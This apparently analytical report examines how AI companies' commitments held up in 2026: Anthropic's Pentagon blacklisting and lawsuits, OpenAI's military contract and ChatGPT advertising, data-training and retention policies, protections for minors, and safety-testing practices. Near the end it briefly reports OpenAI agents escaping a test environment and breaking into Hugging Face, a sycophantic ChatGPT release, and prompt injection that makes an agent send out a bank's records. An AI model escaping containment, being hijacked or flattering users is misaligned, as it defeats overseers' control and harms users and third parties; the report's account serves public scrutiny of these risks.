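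The formal letter, which Anthropic received on March 4, was narrower in scope. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts and left the "vast majority" of customers unaffected. He offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost during the transition.

### Should a supplier have a veto?

The Pentagon has a stronger case than its officials made on social media. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, put it most clearly. In an AFPI statement, he argued that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove the officials who decide how the country fights, but not Anthropic's directors. If every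 supplier of software, satellites and fuel wrote its own list of acceptable missions, a commander would have to plan around all of the lists.

The worry was also practical. Ma (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said he was shocked to discover the department's reliance on Anthropic. Michael told the court that, in a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. An officer under attack would not want to wait for a software company's approval. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to it.

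All of this is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Amodei repeatedly offered to make easy, but a much weaker reason to stop other companies from buying Claude. The word "veto" also overstates Anthropic's power. Once the Pentagon had installed a model, Anthropic could not change it, monitor it or shut it off. At most, it could complain afterwards that the contract had been breached. The prospect of a complaint can still influence a cautious official, and a model might refuse a task because of its training, but neither lets the company intervene during an operation.

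### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within a day of the blacklisting. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two are nearly the same as Anthropic's. Yet the contract lets the Pentagon use the models for "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had refused.

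Whether the red lines bind depends on how one reads a few clauses. The published text bars the model from directing autonomous weapons on its own wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so it forbids only what other rules already forbid. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and sets out tests and reviews, but it does not ban the weapons. A weapon that satisfied the directive would probably satisfy the clause. The first version of the surveillance clause had a similar weakness, since it forbade "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information in line with existing authorities. The Decoder remarked that the phrase about lawful use leaves plenty of room for interpretation.

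OpenAI responds that the contract is only one layer of protection. It runs the models in its own cloud setup, controls and can update the filters, and has staff with security clearances take part in the work. The Pentagon gets no copy to install on a drone, which would need a model on board. These are advantages over Anthropic's arrangement, which had stricter wording but gave the company no way to check compliance. The protection is still incomplete, because a model in the cloud could choose targets and send them to a weapon over a data link. OpenAI also says its contract applies the relevant laws and policies as they stand today. The published extract includes a specific date for the weapons directive, but it names the surveillance laws without specifying which version applies.

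On March 2, OpenAI and the Pentagon added language that rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. This directly addressed Amodei's main example. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The words "deliberate" and "intentionally" still leave room for surveillance that officials describe as incidental. In a leaked message to employees, Amodei dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater". He later apologized for the tone and said the message didn't reflect his considered views.

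The timing of the amendment supports a revenue explanation, at least in part. Consumers supplied most of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026, and many were angry. The company strengthened its wording after three days of bad publicity had brought the subject to the attention of paying ChatGPT users.

OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. That spring the Pentagon made agreements for classified work with several more suppliers, including Google and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. Google returned to classified military AI about eight years after its employees had pressured it to leave Maven. xAI had no general ban on military use to drop.

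### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and challenges to each designation go to a different court. So on March 9 Anthropic sued in a federal district court in San Francisco and petitioned the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures on March 26. The administration then removed the labels and allowed government employees and contractors to keep using Claude, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. The circuit judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's need to manage its own technology during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

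On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The only official justification was a four-page memo in which Michael called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. Two days after signing it, and a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here." By April the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on the company's new model, Mythos. Lin found all this hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. She threw out the designation and made her order permanent (Gellis and Masnick, 2026, *Supply chain risk stories*), but stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

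The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down during military operations. Katsas also rejected the retaliation claim, in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). He noted that Anthropic had argued for limits on military AI since its founding, and that the Pentagon had hired it anyway. He added that the Pentagon did not retaliate even after Amodei's long January essay on the subject, and acted only when negotiations over the clause broke down. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not authorize the designation. At the hearing in May she had called it "a spectacular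 overreach", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarizes Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

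The courts disagree about what caused the designation, and the answer affects how much a company risks by restricting military use. If Katsas is right, refusing the clause was enough to cause the designation, and any company that keeps such a limit faces the same danger. If Lin is right, the publicity caused it, so a company might keep similar limits with much less risk by arguing for them in private.

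### Did the refusal pay?

The episode looks like a natural experiment. Within a single week, two companies that sell competing models faced much the same demand from the same customer, and one refused while the other signed.

The contract itself was a minor loss for Anthropic. It was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year, which is less than 1 percent of the roughly $14 billion in annualized revenue the company had reached that February. In a March court filing, Anthropic's chief financial officer said a far larger sum was at risk, hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue and possibly several billion. The company feared losing between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients if the measures took full effect. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it,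 and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

The gains appeared just as quickly. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that on February 28, the day after the blacklisting, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 percent from the day before and downloads of Claude rose 51 percent. Claude went to the top of Apple's App Store. Anthropic's annualized revenue, a recent month's sales projected over a year, climbed from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $30 billion by early April. Those two revenue figures alone don't show that defying the Pentagon was good for business.

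The dates don't support that. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported on March 3 that annualized revenue had already passed $19 billion, so nearly half of the increase came before the blacklisting or within four days of it. Revenue grew by about 9 percent a week from New Year to March 3 and about 10 percent a week from then until early April, a difference too small to be meaningful with figures this rough.

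Demand for programming help explains the growth much better. The Decoder's *Anthropic nears $20 billion revenue run rate despite Pentagon feud* attributes the growth particularly to Claude Code. Sacra puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at roughly 900 percent as of September, which means existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before. Those customers had chosen Claude well before the quarrel with the Pentagon became public.

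Protest downloads would have had to be very numerous to add much to Anthropic's revenue. At $20 a month, or $240 a year, Anthropic would have needed about 46 million new subscribers to account for its $11 billion of annualized growth after March 3. That is more than the roughly 40 million smaller customers it had in total by September. The 295 percent increase in ChatGPT deletions means that about four times as many people deleted the app as on the previous day, which may still be a small fraction of its users. The episode hurt OpenAI's reputation but probably didn't reduce its revenue much.

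The losses are also hard to measure. Anthropic told the courts that the designation had cost it billions in lost business, but nobody can observe the contracts it would have won otherwise, and Lin's March order prevented some of the damage. Anthropic could still lose business. After the September ruling, lawyers writing in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and said customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

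Even if the refusal turned out to be profitable, that wouldn't show that it looked profitable on February 26, because Anthropic's leaders had to decide without knowing how consumers or judges would react. Suppose they saw a one-in-four chance that the Pentagon would carry out its threat and expected to lose $3 billion if it did (both numbers are invented). The expected loss would be $750 million, plus up to $100 million a year from the contract. For the refusal to be profitable, customers worth about $850 million would have to be ready to leave if Anthropic gave in. There is no public sign that any large customer had demanded these two limits, and banks and software firms had little reason to. At the time, the dispute looked like a threat to the business. Kahn (2026), in *In its fight with the Pentagon, Anthropic confronts one of the biggest*, wrote the day before the refusal that the dispute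 might be the company's worst crisis yet.

This may not have been a plain sacrifice. Anthropic's leaders may have thought Hegseth was bluffing, since the government had never applied the label to an American company and was also threatening to declare Claude indispensable. If so, they thought they were risking a small contract rather than billions. They may also have expected public sympathy. Michael's memo accused them of using the negotiations for public relations, and a company that sells itself on safety would have looked foolish giving way in front of its customers and staff.

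I don't think either reason was enough to make refusing look profitable in advance. By February 26 the threat was explicit and had a deadline, and OpenAI soon showed that a company could sign the clause, announce nearly the same red lines and keep the customer. Anthropic could have tried for a similar compromise but risked far more instead. That choice is hard to explain by revenue, so conviction is the more likely reason. Revenue better explains why Anthropic had already given up other restrictions, because dropping them kept a valuable customer and drew hardly any public notice.

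## Which promises to users about advertising, data and age limits have lasted?

Ordinary users have far less bargaining power than the Pentagon or a large bank. Most pay nothing, and few can check what a company does with their conversations. AI companies have still made them many promises about advertising, privacy and protection from harm. Two older internet businesses had already shown that advertising money can weaken such promises.

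In their 1998 paper introducing Google, Sergey Brin and Larry Page predicted that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". The top result for "cellular phone" in their prototype was a study of the risks of phoning while driving, and they doubted that a search engine paid by phone companies could justify that result to its advertisers. Google began selling search ads in 2000. In 2004 it told investors that it took no payment for its ordinary results, and it still keeps them separate from ads. But by 2014 it had removed the shaded background that made the ads easy to spot, leaving only a small label.

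WhatsApp promised to carry no ads at all. Its founders, Jan Koum and Brian Acton, explained the policy in 2012 and charged users about $1 a year instead. When Facebook agreed to buy the company for $19 billion in February 2014, Koum assured users that ads would not interrupt their messages. WhatsApp dropped the fee in January 2016, and that August it began sharing users' phone numbers and other data with Facebook, partly to improve ad targeting. Acton left in 2017 and Koum in 2018. Ads appeared in June 2025, in a separate tab for status updates and channels. The full promise had lasted eleven years under an owner that earns most of its revenue from advertising, and WhatsApp still keeps ads out of private chats.

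### Advertising in ChatGPT

In May 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called advertising a "last resort" for the company. He also called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling". *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes the second remark alongside internal documents projecting $14 billion in losses by the end of 2026. Altman hadn't promised never to sell ads, and OpenAI might reasonably argue that losses of that size justified turning to its last resort.

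OpenAI announced its plans for ads in ChatGPT, along with five principles, on January 16, 2026, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). It began testing ads on February 9 with logged-in American adults on the Free plan and on Go, the $8 plan. Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Education accounts have no ads. People on the Free plan can turn ads off, but then get fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation.

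| Principle | What OpenAI promised in January 2026 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission alignment | Advertising supports wider access to AI | Restated, but too general to test |
| Answer independence | Ads do not influence answers and are separate and labeled | Restated; outsiders can check the labels but not the influence |
| Conversation privacy | Advertisers do not see conversations, and OpenAI does not sell users' data | Restated; OpenAI itself uses chats to choose ads |
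| Choice and control | Users can turn off personalization, clear their ad data and always find a way to avoid ads | Kept |
| Long-term value | OpenAI does not optimize for time spent and puts trust before revenue | Restated; outsiders cannot check it |

The clearest change was to a more specific promise in the same announcement, that ads would not be eligible to appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". In April, OpenAI stopped automatically blocking ads from conversations that seek medical, legal or financial advice, according to the changelog in its *Ad policies* (2026). Conversations about a user's own sensitive health condition, grief or serious money trouble remain off limits, and so does political advocacy. Someone who asks what dental implants usually cost might therefore see an ad for a dentist, while someone who describes their own cancer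 diagnosis should not see any ads.

OpenAI has also allowed ads from more of the businesses that want to reach such people. It can now approve American advertisers for health insurance, hospitals, credit cards and personal loans, among other things, and in August it began allowing licensed American lawyers to advertise. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* pointed out that month that OpenAI had never amended the launch post. The promise about regulated topics lasted less than three months before OpenAI narrowed it.

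Search Engine Journal also describes a test by SE Ranking, which sells ad-tracking software. On July 23, SE Ranking collected ChatGPT's responses to 50,006 commercial prompts and found ads on about 26 percent of them, and on 29 percent of those in its healthcare category. The test shows that health has become an ordinary subject for advertising in ChatGPT. It doesn't show that OpenAI broke its remaining rules, because SE Ranking didn't publish its prompts and a shopping question about vitamins isn't a personal health conversation.

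Most of the remaining limits also suit advertisers. OpenAI says its placement rules protect users' trust and help advertisers avoid unsuitable conversations. A hotel chain doesn't want its name under a discussion of suicide, so OpenAI would have a commercial reason to keep ads away from such conversations even if it didn't care about users. Medical and financial advice is an exception, because many insurers and lenders would pay to appear next to it.

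Targeting has become more commercial as well. In February, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) said the company would match ads to the current conversation, past chats and earlier responses to ads, and would show the most relevant one first. Its current help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, says it also considers how much each advertiser bids. By October, OpenAI was using a custom language model to work out what a user wanted over several turns of conversation and to run the auction, according to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026). None of this breaks the promise of independent answers, since OpenAI runs the ads on separate systems from the model that writes the answers. But users have to take that separation on trust, since nobody outside the company had verified its claims, according to Infinity Compliance's *OpenAI’s Privacy Policy and Ads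 Principles seem at odds*.

ConductAtlas (2026), a firm that tracks changes in companies' terms, reported that in June OpenAI removed descriptions of the ad personalization controls from its privacy policy. OpenAI also removed a disclosure that advertisers might send it information about users' purchases. The controls still seem to exist, because the help page still explains how to use them.

OpenAI's protection of minors also has a gap. The company doesn't show ads to accounts that it believes belong to people under 18, and it uses a model to guess the age of users who haven't stated it. But it now shows ads to some people who haven't logged in, whereas the original test covered only logged-in adults. If a 14-year-old opens ChatGPT without an account, OpenAI has much less information for guessing their age. To address this, it shows logged-out visitors only ads that it considers suitable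 for all ages.

### Will the paid plans stay free of ads?

ChatGPT advertising has grown quickly since August, when its annualized revenue reached $1 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* later reported more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August. In early December, finance chief Sarah Friar said annualized ad revenue had risen from $2 billion before the holidays to $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The $3 billion rate may well be a seasonal peak. It would be 7 or 8 percent of OpenAI's revenue at the third quarter's pace of about $40 billion a year.

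Even at the peak figure, OpenAI has little reason to put ads on its paid plans. Spread over 1.2 billion weekly users, $3 billion comes to $2.50 per person a year, while a Plus subscriber pays $240. If ads earned only $2.50 a year per Plus account, OpenAI would lose money once about one subscriber in a hundred cancelled because of them.

The average probably understates what a subscriber is worth to advertisers, because subscribers tend to be richer and many free users live where OpenAI doesn't yet sell ads. Meta earned more than $200 per Facebook user in the United States and Canada in 2023. If ads in ChatGPT became that valuable, the promise to Plus subscribers could start to cost more than it earns. Battelle, who wrote a history of Google, thinks OpenAI hopes to repeat Google's and Facebook's success, though he doesn't regard the cases as the same (*Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early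 Google and Facebook Growth*, 2026).

### Anthropic's promise to carry no ads

Anthropic promised on February 4, 2026, that Claude would "remain ad-free". In *Claude is a space to think*, it ruled out sponsored links beside conversations, answers influenced by advertisers, and unrequested product placements. It argued that if a user mentioned trouble sleeping, an assistant with ads would have a reason to look for something to sell as well as to consider causes such as stress and habits. Anthropic objected even to ads kept separate from the answers, because they would give it an incentive to lengthen conversations when the most useful one might be short.

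The company also argued that advertising tends to expand once revenue targets depend on it. OpenAI's April revision, two months later, fits that prediction on a small scale.

The promise to keep ads out of Claude costs Anthropic very little. If Claude had 100 million free users (an invented number) and earned OpenAI's $2.50 a year from each, ads would bring in $250 million, less than half a percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue of about $68 billion in the third quarter. The promise may also have helped to sell subscriptions, since PPC Land reported that the announcement coincided with a multimillion-dollar Super Bowl campaign criticizing ads in ChatGPT.

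Anthropic's promise not to advertise to users is a good example of an incentive-compatible commitment, so its survival so far is little evidence of the company's convictions. It would be stronger evidence if free users became a heavy expense and Anthropic still refused to advertise to them. The company has left itself room to change the policy in that situation by promising to explain its reasons if it needs to "revisit this approach".

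Meta and xAI never made such a promise, and both moved toward advertising early. Elon Musk told marketers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear in Grok's suggestions. In December 2025 Meta began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose their ads on Facebook and Instagram. Meta excluded subjects such as health, religion and politics, but in most countries users of the assistant could not opt out.

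### Whose data may companies train on?

Anthropic and OpenAI both serve businesses and consumers, which allows a cleaner comparison because the same executives make promises to both groups. OpenAI stopped training on data from its paid API by default in March 2023 and made the same promise for ChatGPT Enterprise when it launched that August. It kept training on consumers' chats unless they opted out. The promise to businesses plainly helped sales, because companies had started to build products on the API and many would not otherwise have sent it their own customers' records.

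Anthropic's policy on consumer data was stricter at first. It didn't train on consumers' chats unless they gave permission, for instance by submitting feedback, or its safety systems flagged a conversation. It dropped this promise on August 28, 2025, when it announced that it would train on new and resumed chats from people on the Free, Pro and Max plans unless they opted out. Existing users saw a large "Accept" button above a smaller switch, already turned on, that allowed training. Anthropic also extended storage from 30 days to five years for users who allowed training.

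The new terms didn't apply to business plans or the API. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) quotes a company statement that Anthropic has "never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and never will". This closely matches the invented example about data. Conviction alone can't explain why the same leaders treated business customers and other users differently. Business customers spend more, have lawyers to read the terms, and can sue over a breach of contract.

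Revenue is not the only possible reason. A law firm's files contain other people's confidential information, so training on them raises legal and ethical problems that training on a consumer's request for a recipe does not. Competition also mattered, because OpenAI and Google already trained on consumer chats by default. Anthropic said the data would improve Claude's coding and reasoning, and it would have fallen behind without it. But competition affected the decision through revenue, since abstaining had become more expensive and few consumers were likely to leave over the training.

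A court can also override a promise about data. In May 2025, a judge hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, which it normally erased within 30 days. The order lasted until September and did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero-retention agreements, a protection that consumers could not buy.

### When privacy and safety conflicted

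Zero data retention means an AI company deletes a customer's prompts and the model's responses as soon as it has processed them. Many banks, hospitals and law firms require it. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 with a rule that it would store all traffic for at least 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned customers that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements, even if they used the models through another company's cloud.

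Anthropic had a safety reason for breaking its privacy promise. A person planning a cyberattack can split the work into small requests that each look harmless. A filter that checks one request at a time may miss the pattern, but an investigator with a month of records might find it. Some of the misuse Anthropic had seen came from criminals using credentials stolen from its business customers, so a customer's good reputation did not guarantee that its account was being used legitimately.

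The retention rule cost Anthropic business. Willing reports that Microsoft restricted its own employees' use of the models and that firms in regulated industries could not adopt them. Anthropic discussed the problem with more than 100 enterprise customers, many of whom understood the safety argument but still couldn't accept the storage. According to Mowshowitz, the company's prospectus also discusses Fable's retention problem, which he lists among several likely reasons for slower growth in the third quarter. He also mentions a strong rival model from OpenAI and users' dislike of some versions of Opus, so it is unclear how much of the slowdown the rule caused.

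OpenAI increased the pressure in August by announcing a system that would monitor for misuse without keeping customers' prompts. On August 31, less than three months after imposing the rule, Anthropic announced a similar compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. It keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls and lets the customer decide who reviews suspicious activity. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with zero retention. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on November 23 that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

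Anthropic has kept the original safety rule in a narrower form. In *Covered Models*, its list of models that need extra safeguards, 30-day storage remains the default for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Zero retention is a temporary exception that the company can withdraw, and filters still check everyone's requests as they arrive.

How much safety the compromise loses depends on who is misusing the model. If a thief has stolen a bank's credentials, the bank has good reason to review the records carefully because it wants to catch the thief. A customer that is itself doing something dangerous has no such reason, so leaving the review to the customer would be a serious weakness. The problem with the temporary exception is that nobody can search for a pattern in records that no longer exist.

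Anthropic's leaders imposed the rule even though they could have foreseen that banks would object, which is some evidence that they will give up revenue for safety. This evidence is weaker than the Pentagon dispute because they gave way once large customers complained and a rival offered an alternative. Reliance on business revenue had kept customers' data out of training, but here it also weakened a safety measure that protected outsiders.

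### Sexual content, companions and minors

A chatbot that people find hard to leave is worth much more to a company that sells advertising or consumer subscriptions than to one that charges a bank for processing documents. So we might expect limits on romantic chatbots and on use by minors to be weakest at the companies that earn the most from engagement.

OpenAI long kept erotica out of ChatGPT. When an interviewer asked Altman in August 2025 for a decision that was best for the world but not for winning the AI race, he replied that "we haven't put a sex bot avatar in ChatGPT yet". In October he announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for verified adults from December. He described this as treating adults like adults, and said OpenAI could relax its restrictions because it now had better tools for protecting people in distress.

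The commercial pressure went beyond erotica. *The New York Times* reported in November 2025 that OpenAI had released an especially flattering version of ChatGPT that spring after tests showed that users were more likely to return to it each day, although staff responsible for the model's behavior had misgivings. OpenAI withdrew it within days. The newspaper also reported that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, set a goal in October of raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. This goal doesn't contradict the fifth advertising principle, which OpenAI published later, because a company can pursue it without maximizing time spent. But it suggests that the principle leaves out an important kind of engagement, which is how often users return.

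Lawsuits pushed OpenAI to add protections for minors. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months before killing himself, sued the company. OpenAI promised parental controls within days and introduced them in September. It also began developing a system to predict users' ages, which it rolled out widely in January 2026. OpenAI now also relies on this system to decide who may see ads, and would need it to offer erotica only to adults, so it might keep the system for commercial reasons even if the lawsuits stopped.

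OpenAI first postponed the erotica from December to early 2026. In March the *Financial Times* reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely after staff and investors raised concerns. By then OpenAI was turning toward business customers, who had little use for erotica. Advertising wouldn't have paid for it either, because OpenAI's ad policies of November 2026 still exclude sexual and erotic conversations. The plan would have brought in mostly subscription revenue, and it carried considerable legal risk while the lawsuits continued.

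Pulling back was much harder for Character.AI because companionship was its product and teenagers were among its keenest users. Two former Google researchers founded the company in 2021 to let people talk with invented characters, and it earned money from subscriptions and ads. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued it over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its characters. Character.AI added a separate model for teenagers that December and reports for parents the following spring, but it kept letting minors chat.

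More families sued, and in September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission demanded information from Character.AI, OpenAI, Meta and four other companies about their chatbots' effects on children. In late October Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by November 25. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said that minors made up less than 10 percent of its users. Excluding them would cost revenue, but by then each new case could cost far more, so the lawsuits had raised L in the earlier formula enough to make the age limit financially worthwhile.

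Evidence of commercial pressure at Meta comes from inside the company. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Mark Zuckerberg had pushed staff to make Meta's chatbots more engaging by loosening their limits. In August, Reuters revealed internal standards that allowed the chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Later that month, 44 attorneys general wrote to warn AI companies that the companies would answer for harm to children. Within days, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to flirt with teenagers or discuss self-harm with them.

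Meta went further in January 2026 and suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters, shortly before a trial in New Mexico over child safety on its platforms. It said the suspension would last until it had a new version with parental controls. The timing suggests that legal risk mattered more than a change in the company's views, though bad publicity at the same time could have had the same effect.

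xAI is the clearest case of revenue shaping a restriction. It introduced a flirtatious animated companion for Grok in July 2025, aimed at paying subscribers. Around the New Year, people used Grok to make sexualized images of real women and some children, and posted them on X. The company's first response was to limit image generation on X to paying subscribers. Only within the following week, as regulators in several countries opened investigations, did it block such edits of real people for subscribers too.

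## Which safety tests do companies keep paying for?

A company can ban erotic chats with a line in its usage policy, but a safety test takes staff, computing power and time before a release. A test can reveal faults in the model, and whether finding them is worth the money to the company depends largely on who they would harm.

Some tests look for faults that would hurt the customer. In prompt injection, for example, instructions hidden in an email can make an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, send out a bank's records. The bank wants the AI company to test for this, and fixing the fault improves the product.

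Tests for unreliable answers, data leaks and offensive output also help a company improve its product. Tests for whether a model could help someone grow a pathogen, or hides misbehavior from its developers, mainly give the company reasons to strengthen its safeguards or delay a release.

### What buyers and insurers ask for

Business buyers put their worries about leaks and hijacking in writing. American universities send software suppliers a standard questionnaire, the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit. Its fourth version, released in 2025, asks whether a supplier limits a language model's privileges by default, which reduces the damage a hijacked model can do. In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to write AI contracts that let them keep checking a system's performance and risks after buying it.

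Buyers also look for certificates. ISO 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets out how an organization should manage the risks of its AI systems. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists it among the standards that inform the company's approach, and Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified. To earn a certificate, a company must convince an auditor that it has a working process for assessing risk, but the standard sets no score that a model has to reach.

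Insurers have begun to ask for something closer to a test result. AIUC, a start-up that insures AI agents, published a standard in 2025 that calls for outside testing at least every three months. The tests cover resistance to attack, harmful output and invented facts. The standard also calls for safeguards against catastrophic misuse, so insurers give some weight to harm to third parties. But they worry about possible claims against the policyholder, and a shop that runs a customer service agent is unlikely to face a claim involving a pathogen.

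### How testing time shrank

The companies have nonetheless promised to test for dangerous abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares their policies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all say when or how often they will test, and all four intend to draw out a model's full abilities when they do. xAI's policy includes neither promise. However, a company can keep a promise to test before release whether it tests for six months or a week, and testing time has tended to shrink.

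OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. *The Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that the company had compressed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a May launch date, and had invited staff to the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI denied cutting corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

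In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's staff and outside testers had days for safety testing that had once taken months. Some had less than a week to test o3, a model built for multi-step reasoning. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

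That reply is fair for some tests, since a computer can put ten thousand fixed questions to a model overnight. But fixed questions only reveal problems that someone has already thought of. An expert exploring a new model by hand may need weeks to notice what it can do, as the GPT-4 tester's experience suggests.

By late 2026, a six-month test would hardly have fit the release schedule. Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (September 9, 2026) described OpenAI's safeguards for its Astra model. Ten weeks later, on November 17, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety test results, dated its report on a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Companies can start testing before they finish training, so the gap between releases doesn't show how long testing took. They rarely publish how many days their testers had.

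The timing of outside tests matters as well as their length. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo, which looks for deceptive behavior in AI models, argues that such late tests could not have caught the problem behind the break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

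Companies have since added some earlier checks. Lehane says OpenAI required Astra to pass an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, before more OpenAI staff could use it. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic is introducing a 14-day wait before a new model may help improve later ones. Neither check directly delays a sale, so both are easier to keep than a two-week delay before launch.

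Pressure can also affect the conclusions companies draw from tests. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. He said the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because the alternative might have been a ruinous slowdown. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments.

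A company may also decide that no new test is due. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard problems. It scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after a material increase in performance. When Gallagher's organization, the Midas Project, asked about them, Google said its tests of the older model applied, and later added that it had run more. A week afterward it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on that model. Google may well have done the tests, but nobody outside the company could check.

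OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking ability as high, which on some readings of its own framework called for extra protection against misbehavior by the model itself. OpenAI answered that the rule applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, but it had no robust test for that ability. A company in that position loses money by developing a better test, since the result could only add to its obligations. xAI had a usable test and released a coding model that failed it, arguing that the limit did not apply to coding.

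### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would work out how people could control AI far more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured, over the next four years. The announcement also invited researchers to apply, so the company could expect some benefits from the promise right away.

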